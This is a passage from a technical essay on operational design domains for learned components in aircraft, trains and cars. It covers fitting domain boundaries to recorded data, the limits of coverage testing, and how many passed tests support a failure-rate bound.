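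These lists give testers good questions to ask about a network that seems to rely on tyre marks. They are weaker as a boundary, as Cappi and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the markings disappear at a distance and a real runway may then lack a primary concept. Finding the concepts in a new image also requires a person or another recognition program, which is the same difficulty Mozumder and colleagues had with "in the same lane".

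The camera is also part of $w$. In the real landing footage, runways tend to appear towards the bottom right, apparently because of where people mounted their cameras in the cockpit. Cappi and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether their synthetic images represent real ones.

### A case where image limits work

Much of this difficulty disappears when engineers control the scene. In 2025, the French research programme Confiance.ai invited competitors to inspect photographs of welds on Renault car bodies. According to Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a program should classify each weld as sound or defective, or answer "unknown" and leave it to a human operator. The ODD is explicitly a set of input images:

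- luminosity between 60 and 140,
- the weld rotated by no more than 10° either way,
- the part shifted by up to 5 mm, or about 100 pixels, and
- variable blur, with no limit.

Luminosity is given in lumens, but lumens measure the light a lamp emits, so the figures are probably average pixel values. On any scale, anyone can calculate an image's brightness from the image alone. If the upper limit is 140, an image at 141 is outside, whatever caused its brightness. The same image can no longer be on both sides of the boundary, because the boundary is now defined on $x$ instead of $c$.

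Such limits are practical in a factory because the camera, the lighting and the type of part stay much the same. If an image falls outside them, the result is "unknown" and the operator looks at the weld, which takes a little time. An aircraft half a mile from the runway has no comparably easy fallback.

Rotation and position are harder to check than brightness because a program has to find the weld first. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later description of the dataset, lists measured values for blur and luminosity. It lists rotation and shift only for synthetic images, where the software that made the images applied a chosen amount of each. Another problem is that the ODD sets no limit on blur, so it includes images too blurred to show anything.

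The competition tested whether programs could recognise images from outside the domain, but it used easy examples. In its answers to competitors, Confiance AI said that people could classify these test images without hesitation, with clear pictures inside the domain and pictures with very poor visibility outside it. A program could score well on them without being able to tell 139 from 141. If the poor visibility came from blur, the written ODD would still count those images as inside.

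The limits also don't describe the defects. Only 500 of the 22,851 images in the original dataset show a defective weld. A new image can be within the limits on brightness and angle and still show a kind of crack that doesn't appear in any of those 500.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, presents the example as a simple model for the rail industry and combines it with DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification for rail ODDs published in May 2025. Like EASA, the specification applies the term to an AI system or one of its features. It lists working out which sensors or data are needed to detect the ODD's limits as one purpose of an ODD. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues propose defining the ODD after collecting the data, which risks fitting the boundary to whatever the data contain.

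Their version of the weld example allows rotation of up to 30° either way, although they attribute it to Confiance.ai, whose limit is 10°. Limits on images, like limits on roads, can be miscopied. Here, the error puts a weld photographed at 20° inside the ODD, although the original excludes it.

### Can anyone specify a domain that called for learning?

Dario and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all these attempts. They note that in most cases engineers use machine learning because nobody can specify the operational domain well, and a network can learn from examples instead. If so, a regulator who requires an ODD is asking for a specification that engineers were unable to provide.

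They reply that engineers can still specify the conditions for the system as a whole, using variables such as position, speed and weather. Aircraft landing supports this. Nobody has a rule that picks out pictures of runways, but engineers can measure the descent angle and limit it to between 2.2° and 3.8°. This limit works just as well if a pilot is looking for the runway. The same is true of excluding snow or fog on a road.

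This is a good defence of ODDs as limits on $c$, but it is less convincing for ODDs as limits on a network's inputs, because the objection is about appearance, which also depends on $w$. How much this matters varies. In the take-off example, the unlisted temperature was a single number that engineers could add. On the production line, Renault can keep $w$ small by controlling the lamp and the camera. Carmakers cannot control other people's vans, clothes and road repairs in the same way.

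Careful design can reduce how much a system depends on learning, but it doesn't make the part that is still learned easier to specify. Cappi and colleagues divide their landing system into three stages. A network finds the runway, a second stage locates its four corners, and a third calculates the aircraft's position from the corners without machine learning. The third stage has a specification that testers can check with the projection equations. The first stage must identify which pixels show a runway, and the six limits on the approach hardly help to define which pixels those are.

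## Deriving an operational design domain from data

Engineers who cannot specify a domain in advance may still have thousands of hours of records from it, and could try to fit the ODD boundary to those. This would reverse the usual order. Ryan and McDermid (2024) write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people normally define the domain from what they know of the expected variations and limitations, then use it to plan data collection, testing and deployment.

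In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose fitting the ODD afterwards, to recorded data. They argue that experts can often give the range of a single attribute but find it almost impossible to state beforehand how attributes depend on each other, especially where weather is involved. Records of real operation already contain those dependencies.

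### Ranges, polytopes and hulls

The simplest way to fit a boundary is to take the lowest and highest recorded value of each attribute. Suppose a car's records include speeds from 0 to 130 km/h and bends with a radius of 5 metres or more. Together, these ranges allow a bend of 5-metre radius at 130 km/h. The sideways acceleration would be $v^2/R = 36.1^2/5 \approx 260$ m/s², about 27 times gravity, so no car could take the bend at that speed.

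Most of the space inside such ranges can contain no data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measures this for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It divides relative altitude into 100 intervals, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations. The paper's 1.97 million simulated records cover 6,455 of them, or 3.4%.

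A combination that is missing from the records may be harmless or just untested. The records look the same in both cases, so engineers needed physics to tell them apart. In the simulations, only one of the two aircraft changes height, by at most 3,200 feet per minute, so with ten seconds left it can climb or descend at most 533 feet. If a near-collision means passing within 100 feet vertically, an aircraft more than 633 feet above or below is no threat. This rule and another for aircraft that are moving apart removed 60% of the combinations. The simulations had covered only 2.6% of the rest.

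A polytope, a shape with flat faces, can exclude some impossible combinations. Each face is a linear inequality, such as a speed limit that falls steadily as visibility falls. Experts can write these inequalities by hand and join several polytopes to describe a region with dents or holes.

Engineers can fit a polytope to data automatically by using the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every record. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. The hull also contains every point on a straight line between two records. If a shuttle has run on dry days at −10 °C and in 8 mm/h of rain at 10 °C, its hull includes 4 mm/h of precipitation at 0 °C, which could be freezing rain, although the shuttle may never have driven in it.

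### Building a region from bell curves

Christensen and colleagues start from records that somebody has labelled as inside the ODD. Each record they keep becomes an anchor point, surrounded by a bell-shaped function called its local affinity. For one attribute, anchor $x_i$ with width $\sigma_i$ has the local affinity

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

which is 1 at the anchor and approaches 0 far away. The local affinities of all $N$ anchors combine into

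$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

This is the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. A condition is inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold $\zeta$. With anchors at 0 and 2, a width of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, two test points give:

| Condition | Affinity from anchor 0 | Affinity from anchor 2 | Combined | Result |
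|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 | inside |
| $x = 4$ | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.14 | outside |

The fitted ODD runs from about −1.18 to 3.18, so it extends more than one unit beyond the data at each end.

Repeated records would push the boundary out further. If the anchor at 2 appeared five times, the combined affinity at $x = 4$ would rise from 0.14 to 0.52, and the point would fall inside the domain although the data contained no new condition. Christensen and colleagues therefore merge records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve. This also means that how often a condition was met does not affect the boundary.

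#### Choosing the widths

The widths come from the gaps between anchors. Let $d_i$ be the distance from anchor $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\tilde d$ the median of these distances. Leaving out a tiny lower limit, the width for one attribute is

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\ln N}\;\tilde d\; e^{-d_i/(2\tilde d)}$$

For anchors at 0 and 2, this gives a width of 1.01, almost exactly the width of 1 used in the example. As records become denser, the gaps shrink and the curves narrow. With fixed widths, the overlapping tails of many anchors push the boundary outwards. In one test, as the number of anchors grew, the farthest accepted point outside the true region moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units away with fixed widths, but came within 0.1 units with calibrated widths.

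With several attributes, each anchor has a separate width for each. Its bell curve can stretch along the axes but cannot tilt, so only the arrangement of the anchors can represent a dependence between attributes. This works less well for narrow, slanted regions. On bands of increasing slope with 1,000 anchors, the overlap with the true region fell from 0.92 to 0.74. (Overlap here is the area the two regions share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.)

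#### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold $\zeta$, engineers hold back some of the inside records before building the region. They also choose a false-exclusion budget, the share of similar future records they accept wrongly excluding. With 99 held-back records and a budget of 10%, $\zeta$ is the tenth-lowest affinity among the 99. A new record drawn the same way then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the region. In synthetic tests with this budget, the actual rate was between 9.85% and 10.35%.

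The guarantee applies only to new records drawn in the same way as the held-back ones, which the method picks at random. If the records are successive moments of the same flights, a held-back moment probably has near neighbours among the anchors, while a moment from a new flight may have none. More than 10% of a new flight's moments could then fall outside the region. The budget also does not limit how many unsuitable conditions the region admits.

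#### Shrinking curves near known outside points

Engineers can also supply points known to be outside the domain. The affinity at each of these must not exceed a limit $\xi$, lower than $\zeta$. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest affinity and the anchor that contributes most to that affinity. It multiplies the anchor's squared width by a fixed factor below 1 and repeats both steps until the affinity at every outside point is at most $\xi$. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends.

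Suppose $x = 1$ in the example is a known outside point, the limit is 0.1 and the factor is 0.5. After three reductions for each anchor, the affinity at $x = 1$ falls from 0.85 to 0.04. But the curves shrink on both sides, so the affinity at $x = 2.5$ also falls, from 0.89 to 0.37, and at a threshold of 0.5 that point is outside too. In 72 synthetic configurations, such side effects removed at most 5% of the valid test points that the region had previously accepted.

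### Benchmarks and a convergence proof

Christensen and colleagues compared their tool, autoSAFE, with one-class methods, which learn a region only from examples inside it. They drew 1,000 anchors from each of five regions with known boundaries and tested the methods on points from a box twice as wide. Precision is the share of accepted points that belong to the region, and recall is the share of the region's points that the method accepts. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the results at all thresholds and has a perfect score of 1.

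| Method | Square without a corner | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoSAFE | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Gaussian mixture (a few broad bell curves) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Distance to nearby records | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
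| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The Gaussian mixture scored higher than autoSAFE on all five regions, and the distance to nearby records did almost as well as the mixture. Christensen and colleagues, who don't claim better accuracy, argue that autoSAFE suits a safety case because it gives the same region whatever the order of the records, keeps affinity between 0 and 1, and respects known outside points. Distance to nearby records doesn't depend on their order either, so the handling of outside points seems the more distinctive advantage.

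The hull did badly on the banana and the two discs, as expected. On the ring, however, its overlap with the true region was 0.898, slightly above autoSAFE's 0.892 at a threshold of 0.5. The hole takes up only a sixteenth of the disc, so filling it in barely lowers the overlap. If the hole stood for icy bends taken at speed, including it in the domain would be the most important error, yet the overlap score would still be good.

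High scores in the table do not guarantee a good boundary, because they mainly reflect whether points inside the region have higher affinities than points outside it. With five attributes and a threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE accepted 86% of the points outside the region. Useful thresholds in that case lie very close to 1, so the calibration on held-back records is very important.

The paper also contains a proof that, as the number of anchors grows, the volume on which the fitted and true regions disagree shrinks to zero. It assumes that

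- the true region is bounded and has a reasonably regular edge,
- there are at least two attributes,
- the anchors are independent and evenly distributed over the whole region, and
- the widths follow the calibrated rule, with a fixed threshold and no shrinking near outside points.

The assumption about the anchors is the hardest to meet. A fleet collects most of its data on ordinary days, and each moment of a drive resembles the one before. To sample the true region evenly, engineers would already have to know its boundary, which is what they are trying to fit.

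### The collision-avoidance case

For a realistic test, Christensen and colleagues used two experimental neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The vertical system recommends climbing or descending, and the horizontal one recommends turning. The designers had already defined each system's ODD as a list of ranges, which could serve as a reference for comparison.

| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
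|---|---|---|
| Attributes used | 4 | 7 |
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Threshold for a 10% budget | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Precision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Nearly everything the fitted ODDs accepted was inside the reference ODD, but they rejected 41% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the reference ODD.

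The true gap is probably larger, because half of the million test points were small displacements of recorded states. The other half were spread evenly over the reference ranges, widened by 10%. If that means 10% at each end, about 58% of the evenly spread points for the vertical system were valid, which makes 79% of all test points valid, as the paper reports. Points near recorded states then make up 0.5/0.79, or 63%, of the valid points. Recall at the lowest threshold was also 63%, which suggests that the fitted ODD accepted hardly any of the evenly spread points. Recall again reached 63% in a run with only 5,000 anchors, perhaps because its test points were displacements of those anchors.

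Another test removed all states with less than 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to closest approach. The convex hull still accepted 55% of held-back points from this region. AutoSAFE accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given other points from the region labeled as outside the ODD. This is good evidence that the method can produce an ODD with a hole in it, but little evidence about what a sensible ODD for the system would be, since a collision-avoidance system has to work when a collision is close.

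The distance calculation has its own weaknesses. Bearings of 179° and −179° to another aircraft differ by only 2°, but the horizontal version treats them as 358° apart. It also treats the differences between the code numbers of earlier advisories as distances, so advisory 1 counts as closer to 2 than to 4.

### Where the data were collected

A region fitted to recorded data approximates the conditions during recording. These may differ from the conditions the manufacturer designed for and from those in which the system works safely. In ISO's terms, the region is an operational domain, and it becomes an ODD only if the manufacturer adopts it as the design boundary.

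A region fitted to simulated data partly reflects the choices of whoever set up the simulator. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), relative altitudes spanned 93% of the permitted range but clustered within 500 feet of zero. The simulations were built to produce near-collisions, and the kernel study probably used them too.

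In the vertical data, the other aircraft always flies level, so Christensen and colleagues drop its constant vertical speed from the calculation. The fitted ODD therefore gives the same result whether that aircraft is level or climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, although the data contain no climbs. A simple range check on vertical speed would have excluded the climb.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted ODD includes any unsafe conditions in the records and omits valid conditions that the records lack, and that safety within it needs separate evidence. They present the result as one reproducible piece of a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgement. That is fair, but the method also relies on experts at the start, to label records as inside or outside the ODD. If they label every failure as outside, the fitted ODD will exclude the conditions in which the system failed,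 as it excluded low sun in the earlier example of the car.

#### Rare conditions

The width rule gives unusual records small widths. Suppose temperature is the only attribute in a shuttle's ODD, and the 300 anchors include every tenth of a degree from −10.0 °C upwards, plus one reading at −10.5 °C. That reading is five median gaps from its neighbour, so its width is only about 0.02 °C. At a threshold of 0.5, the ODD includes −10.5 °C but excludes −10.4 °C and −10.6 °C.

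Christensen and colleagues regard this caution as an advantage, because sparse data are weak evidence. The caution is reasonable for deciding what testing has covered, but a design boundary set this cautiously would exclude conditions that the manufacturer had designed for, such as a rare cold spell, if they did not occur during data collection.

Engineers can learn more from the fitted region by comparing it with an ODD that experts wrote independently. They need more data on any condition that only the experts included. If a condition occurs only in the records, either the system has been operating where nobody intended it to or the experts overlooked that condition.

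*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) starts from expert knowledge instead of data, with automatic trains as the main example. Experts list the conditions, how often each occurs and how they depend on each other, and an algorithm turns this into a complete probability model. Engineers can then check whether their training data match it. The model keeps the frequencies that the kernel method discards. As with the share of foggy images earlier, these frequencies affect a classifier's measured accuracy. Wiesbrock's example classifier scores 94% on a test set of mostly cats and 86% on one of mostly dogs. However, the experts must supply the dependencies, which Christensen and colleagues consider almost impossible to state beforehand.

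#### Few attributes, no images

The aviation systems have four and seven attributes, and the synthetic tests used up to twelve, but a 640-by-480-pixel camera image has 921,600 values. Storing as many images as the vertical system has anchors would take about 570 gigabytes, and the method would have to compare each new image with all of them. Two photographs of the same empty road, taken a moment apart, can also differ in more pixel values than a photograph with a distant child and one without.

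Christensen and colleagues leave out neural networks that detect unfamiliar inputs, because such a detector would need its own training, safety argument and ODD. For a camera system, engineers could instead apply the kernel method to recorded attributes such as rainfall and sun elevation. The fitted region would describe the conditions in which the camera had operated, but not the vans, clothes and road repairs in front of it.

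## Whether testing across the domain can verify the component

Whether experts write an ODD or engineers fit it to records, developers hope that it will limit what they have to test. The idea, as *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020) puts it, is that the ODD restricts where the automated system is valid, and so confines both the safety case and the verification. For a learned component, this depends on an argument with three premises:

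1. The ODD names every condition that affects how the component behaves.
2. The permitted values of these conditions divide the inputs into classes, and the component behaves alike on all inputs in a class.
3. The tests cover the classes, including combinations of conditions.

If all three are true, passing the tests verifies the component throughout its ODD. All three were true of the speed limiter. Its only condition was speed, its code treated all speeds in a class the same way, and ten tests covered all four classes.

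ISO 34503 builds on the third premise. It requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to measure how much of the test space the scenarios cover. It also recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, for instance by trying to switch the system on where it should not activate. These clauses do not specify how much coverage is enough.

### Conditions that the ODD does not name

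The same ISO standard contradicts the first premise, stating that no practical ODD will be "exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in the place where the system operates. The manufacturer deliberately excluded some of the uncovered conditions, such as snow, and the argument does not apply to them. The problem is the conditions that nobody thought of, which can occur on a permitted road in permitted weather. ISO calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD, which helps with snow but not with a condition missing from the ODD's definition.

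Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list factors that they found relevant in a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. They consider typical ODD descriptions somewhat simplistic, and their own list covers four areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | blue stop signs, lanes that change direction by time of day, temporary rules for a hurricane evacuation |
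| Objects and events | a bouncing drink can, a steel bridge joint, street dining, a funeral procession |
| Manoeuvres and modes | driving with nobody on board, going through a car wash |
| Faults and limitations | smashed insects on a sensor, a half-filled tanker, a bent bracket that misaligns a sensor |

Several items on Koopman and Fratrik's list could directly affect a neural network that processes camera images. Insects can hide part of every image until somebody cleans the lens, and a network may have learnt that stop signs are red and so miss one of another colour. A bent bracket is not an operating condition in SAE's sense, so even a perfect ODD would omit it. Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete".

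Koopman's (2020) blog post *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* distinguishes between measuring how well the tests cover the ODD and measuring how well the ODD describes the real world. Tests can cover the ODD completely even if it describes the real world badly. Suppose a team's tests cover every combination of twelve attributes, and somebody then adds a thirteenth with four values. If all the tests happened to have the same value of the new attribute, coverage drops from 100% to 25%, although nobody has changed the car or the tests.

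Drawing a boundary on a map does not avoid the problem. Koopman's blog gives the example of Canton Avenue, an extremely steep street less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh. Half of it is cobbled, and cars slide down it in winter. Under ISO's rule for zones, an ODD that names the city includes Canton Avenue unless the manufacturer excludes it, even if no tester has heard of it.

Koopman suggests treating failures as signs that the ODD's list of attributes is incomplete. If a car often misjudges how it will move, the list may omit cobblestones. If it mispredicts pedestrians near a military base, the list may omit groups of 10 or 20 people running in formation. This is a good way to improve the list, but each addition comes after a failure, and no number of additions shows that the list is complete.

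### What one passed image shows

The second premise is that testing one member of a class is as good as testing any other. The limiter's code guaranteed this, but nothing in a network ensures that it processes the many images in one ODD class the same way.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the small change to an image that most increased a network's error. They found changes that people can hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. The original and altered images have identical attribute values, so they would fall in the same class however detailed the ODD was. The result shows that the second premise does not hold for every image, although a camera is unlikely to produce such a change by chance.

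Ordinary differences between images can also affect performance. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) present a language for describing and generating test scenes. They started from an image on which a car detector had failed, kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest. The model of the car, its distance from the camera and the angle of view all contributed to the poor performance, and an ODD that permits cars allows all three to vary.

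*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) measures how well a result for a learned lidar detector transfers between conditions. The researchers chose a threshold for the detector's uncertainty under one set of conditions, then tested whether a performance target with a limit of $10^{-2}$ was still met under another. They repeated each test on five splits of the data. The table shows the changes in conditions after which the target was no longer met, each for one measure of uncertainty.

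| Change of conditions | Splits on which the target no longer applied |
|---|---|
| From the nuScenes dataset to the KITTI dataset | 5 of 5 |
| From far to near objects, within nuScenes | 3 of 5 |
| From near to far objects, within KITTI | 1 of 5 |
| From one kind of weather to another | 0 of 5 |

The two datasets come from different cities and different lidar sensors. Changing the dataset or the distance to the objects could invalidate the target, while changing the weather, which an ODD does name, did not clearly do so. The weather result is only weak evidence that the target held, because 72 of the study's 240 outcomes were inconclusive. Testers who sort their data by weather alone could miss the effect of distance, because they would put near and far objects in the same class.

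A single test is weak evidence that a network handles a class of images correctly. If the network fails on a fraction $p$ of the images in the class, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability $1-p$, so a network that fails on half the images passes half the time. At 95% confidence, passing one test rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### Sixteen million combinations

Suppose an ODD has 12 attributes with four permitted values each. The number of combinations is

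$$4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

At one minute per test, running them one after another would take almost 32 years, and each combination would still have only one test.

Software testers often reduce such numbers by pairwise testing, which requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one test. There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values:

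$$\binom{12}{2} \times 4^2 = 66 \times 16 = 1{,}056$$

Each test gives a value to all 12 attributes, so it covers 66 pairs of values. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 1,056 pairs. If low sun on a wet road always makes a system fail, it will fail at least one of those tests.

Pairwise testing gives no such assurance if a failure needs three conditions, such as low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings. There are 220 × 64 = 14,080 possible triples of values, and thirty tests can cover at most 30 × 220 = 6,600 of them, less than half.

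Testing each pair of conditions once also assumes that a bug triggered by a pair appears whenever that pair occurs. This is usually true of ordinary software. But if a network misses one car in a hundred when the sun is low and the road is wet, a single test of that pair will pass 99% of the time, and the team will then count the pair as covered.

Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations of factors can be dangerous even if developers have dealt with each factor separately. They want developers to handle or exclude every combination across all four areas of their list. Developers can't dismiss a combination just because it is unlikely, since unlikely events happen frequently across a large fleet.

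One experiment in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined several extreme environmental conditions with a tree that blocked part of the view. The perception system's output became unreliable from one moment to the next as the car approached. The paper takes this failure as a sign that the system was far outside its ODD. As with low sun and the mirrored tanker, testers who reasoned this way could exclude every failure by declaring its conditions outside the ODD.

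Pairwise tests also sample conditions in the wrong proportions for estimating a failure rate, an objection Wiesbrock raises to combinatorial testing in general. If fog is one of four values for visibility, it appears in about a quarter of the tests, even if only 0.1% of driving takes place in fog. Testing fog this often is useful for finding faults, but it makes the share of failed tests a poor estimate of how often the system will fail on the road.

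### Testing small domains one at a time

Developers can also start with a micro-ODD, a part of an ODD with conditions narrow enough to test thoroughly. Kaakai and colleagues describe this approach as divide and conquer, with separate validation tests for each part.

Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried this in a simulation of a shunting yard in Munich. A locomotive had to move from one track to another in sunny weather, between 10 am and 2 pm. They divided the route into four micro-ODDs, starting a new one where the track layout became more complex. They used a cube instead of listing every possible obstacle, and varied its edge length from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 metres in half-metre steps. Eight arrangements and seven sizes gave 56 tests.

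The system reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres on its own track but missed those of 2.5 and 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. Testers who assumed that small obstacles are the hardest to detect might have tested only the half-metre cube and concluded that the system would also detect larger ones. The detector grouped nearby laser points into clusters, and its default settings did not work for large objects. It was not a neural network, but there is no reason to expect a network to behave more uniformly across sizes.

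The tests exposed two other faults. The locomotive stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track because its map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points. It also failed to stop at its destination because the software had no function for doing so. This is a useful result from 56 tests, and knowing the exact conditions made the faults easier to trace.

The results verify the component only for a sunny midday in one simulated yard. Schäfer and Cichon suggest that cubes could represent most obstacles, but they don't show this, and a person lying between the rails differs from a cube. Dividing an ODD into micro-ODDs doesn't reduce the total number of combinations. If the full ODD has 16,777,216, the micro-ODDs together have the same number. Dividing it does let a manufacturer release the component for the micro-ODDs it has finished testing and leave the others outside the ODD.

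### Adding frequencies to the domain

The probabilistic models that Wiesbrock proposed in September 2026 do without the premise that a component behaves alike throughout a class. Instead, engineers keep dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. Wiesbrock admits that it is hardly possible to do this systematically, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. The method has five steps:

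1. Experts list the objects and conditions in the ODD and divide each attribute into a few values. Every combination of values is a class.
2. They look up how often each value occurs, ignoring the other attributes.
3. They describe dependencies as rules ("no snow when it is warm") or rough curves ("temperature peaks around midday").
4. An algorithm calculates a probability for every class that respects the frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as possible.
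5. Testers draw random classes from the model, choose concrete values within them and render the scenes in a simulator.

For example, suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, there would be warm snowy weather 70% × 5% = 3.5% of the time. The rule against warm snow leaves only one possible set of probabilities:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
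| Cold | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

With more values, many sets of probabilities can fit the same frequencies and rules. The algorithm then picks the set that is closest to the experts' curve, and the experts can add some random variation. The probabilities of combinations are therefore partly a modelling choice, and somebody should check them against real records.

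The main result so far is a worked model of a railway, with weather, track, signals, stations, woods, a train and two cars on roads that cross the line. It generates random scenes, which shows that engineers can write and use such a model. Wiesbrock left out some important dependencies, such as cars slowing down near a crossing, and used uniform distributions for the moving objects. An in-depth trial on an AI system is still to come. Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection, but those experiments used a simple example. There is no evidence yet that a failure rate measured with the railway model would match the rate on a real line.

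### What 30,000 passed tests show

Once test inputs occur with realistic frequencies, developers can make the statistical claim that the component rarely fails, rather than claiming that it works on every input in the ODD. This departs from usual practice in aviation, where, as Pai explains, guidelines for ordinary software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process.

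Suppose a component fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or more at 95% confidence, $n$ must be large enough that a component with that rate would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

About 30,000 tests without a failure are therefore enough. This calculation doesn't require classes, pairs or triples. If the inputs are a random sample of real driving, it doesn't even require a complete list of conditions, because blue stop signs and runners in formation appear in the sample about as often as they do on the road. Samples from a model such as Wiesbrock's don't have this advantage, since they contain only conditions the experts listed.

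A satisfactory component can easily fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that tolerates some failures, where $p_0$ is the permitted rate and $p$ the expected one:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{a\,s + b\,s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2, \qquad s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}, \quad s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

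The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The value of $a$ depends on the risk of rejecting a component with rate $p$, and $b$ depends on the risk of accepting one with rate $p_0$. If both risks are 5%, $a$ and $b$ are each 1.645, and the developers need about 315,000 tests.

The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 images in 17 minutes, probably on one road in one kind of weather. Pai points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input. Repeating an image adds no evidence, and a nearly identical image usually adds very little.

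#### Frequencies that an ODD does not contain

A failure rate applies only to the mix of inputs in the test sample. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) notes that the same object detector, with the same threshold, has different false-alarm rates under blur, noise or fog.

For example, developers might test the earlier network, which errs on one clear image in a million and one foggy image in a hundred, in a region where 0.1% of images are foggy. A test of 30,000 images would include about 30 foggy ones, and the network would have a 72% chance of making no errors. The bound of 1 in 10,000 is correct in that region, since the true error rate is about 1 in 90,000. In a region where 10% of images are foggy, the error rate is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound. Both regions are inside an ODD that permits fog, so checking that the network is within its ODD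 would not reveal the problem.

A road ODD in ISO's format specifies which values are permitted and under what conditions, but not how often they occur. For aviation, Pai calls a careful description of input probabilities a key requirement when defining the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik also include expected distributions among the ODD factors they list for road vehicles.

Developers can get some frequencies from recordings. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, use recorded vehicle trajectories to estimate the distributions of traffic parameters in two types of scenario. They propose judging a test programme by how much of the parameter space it covers and how much error comes from dividing continuous values into intervals. Trajectories describe how vehicles move, but a camera network also depends on how the vehicles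 look. The frequencies can also change after release, and Weissensteiner and Stettinger expect that a growing share of automated vehicles could alter the distributions.

Testing each class separately would remove the need to know how often each class occurs, because if the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in every class, it is also below 1 in 10,000 in any mixture of them. But 30,000 tests for each of 16,777,216 classes come to about $5 \times 10^{11}$ tests, even before allowing for classes that pass by luck. The frequencies of different images within each class, such as images of blue and white vans, would still matter.

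#### An average over the domain

Even with the right frequencies, the bound applies to an average. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that must miss no more than 1 in $10^8$ people on a railway track, and that misses light-skinned people at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$, so the system roughly meets the requirement while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people.

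Wiesbrock proposes testing each group separately, with the other conditions in the proportions that apply to that group. At a limit of 1 in $10^8$, each group needs about 300 million tests without a failure. The method also works only for groups that somebody has thought to separate.

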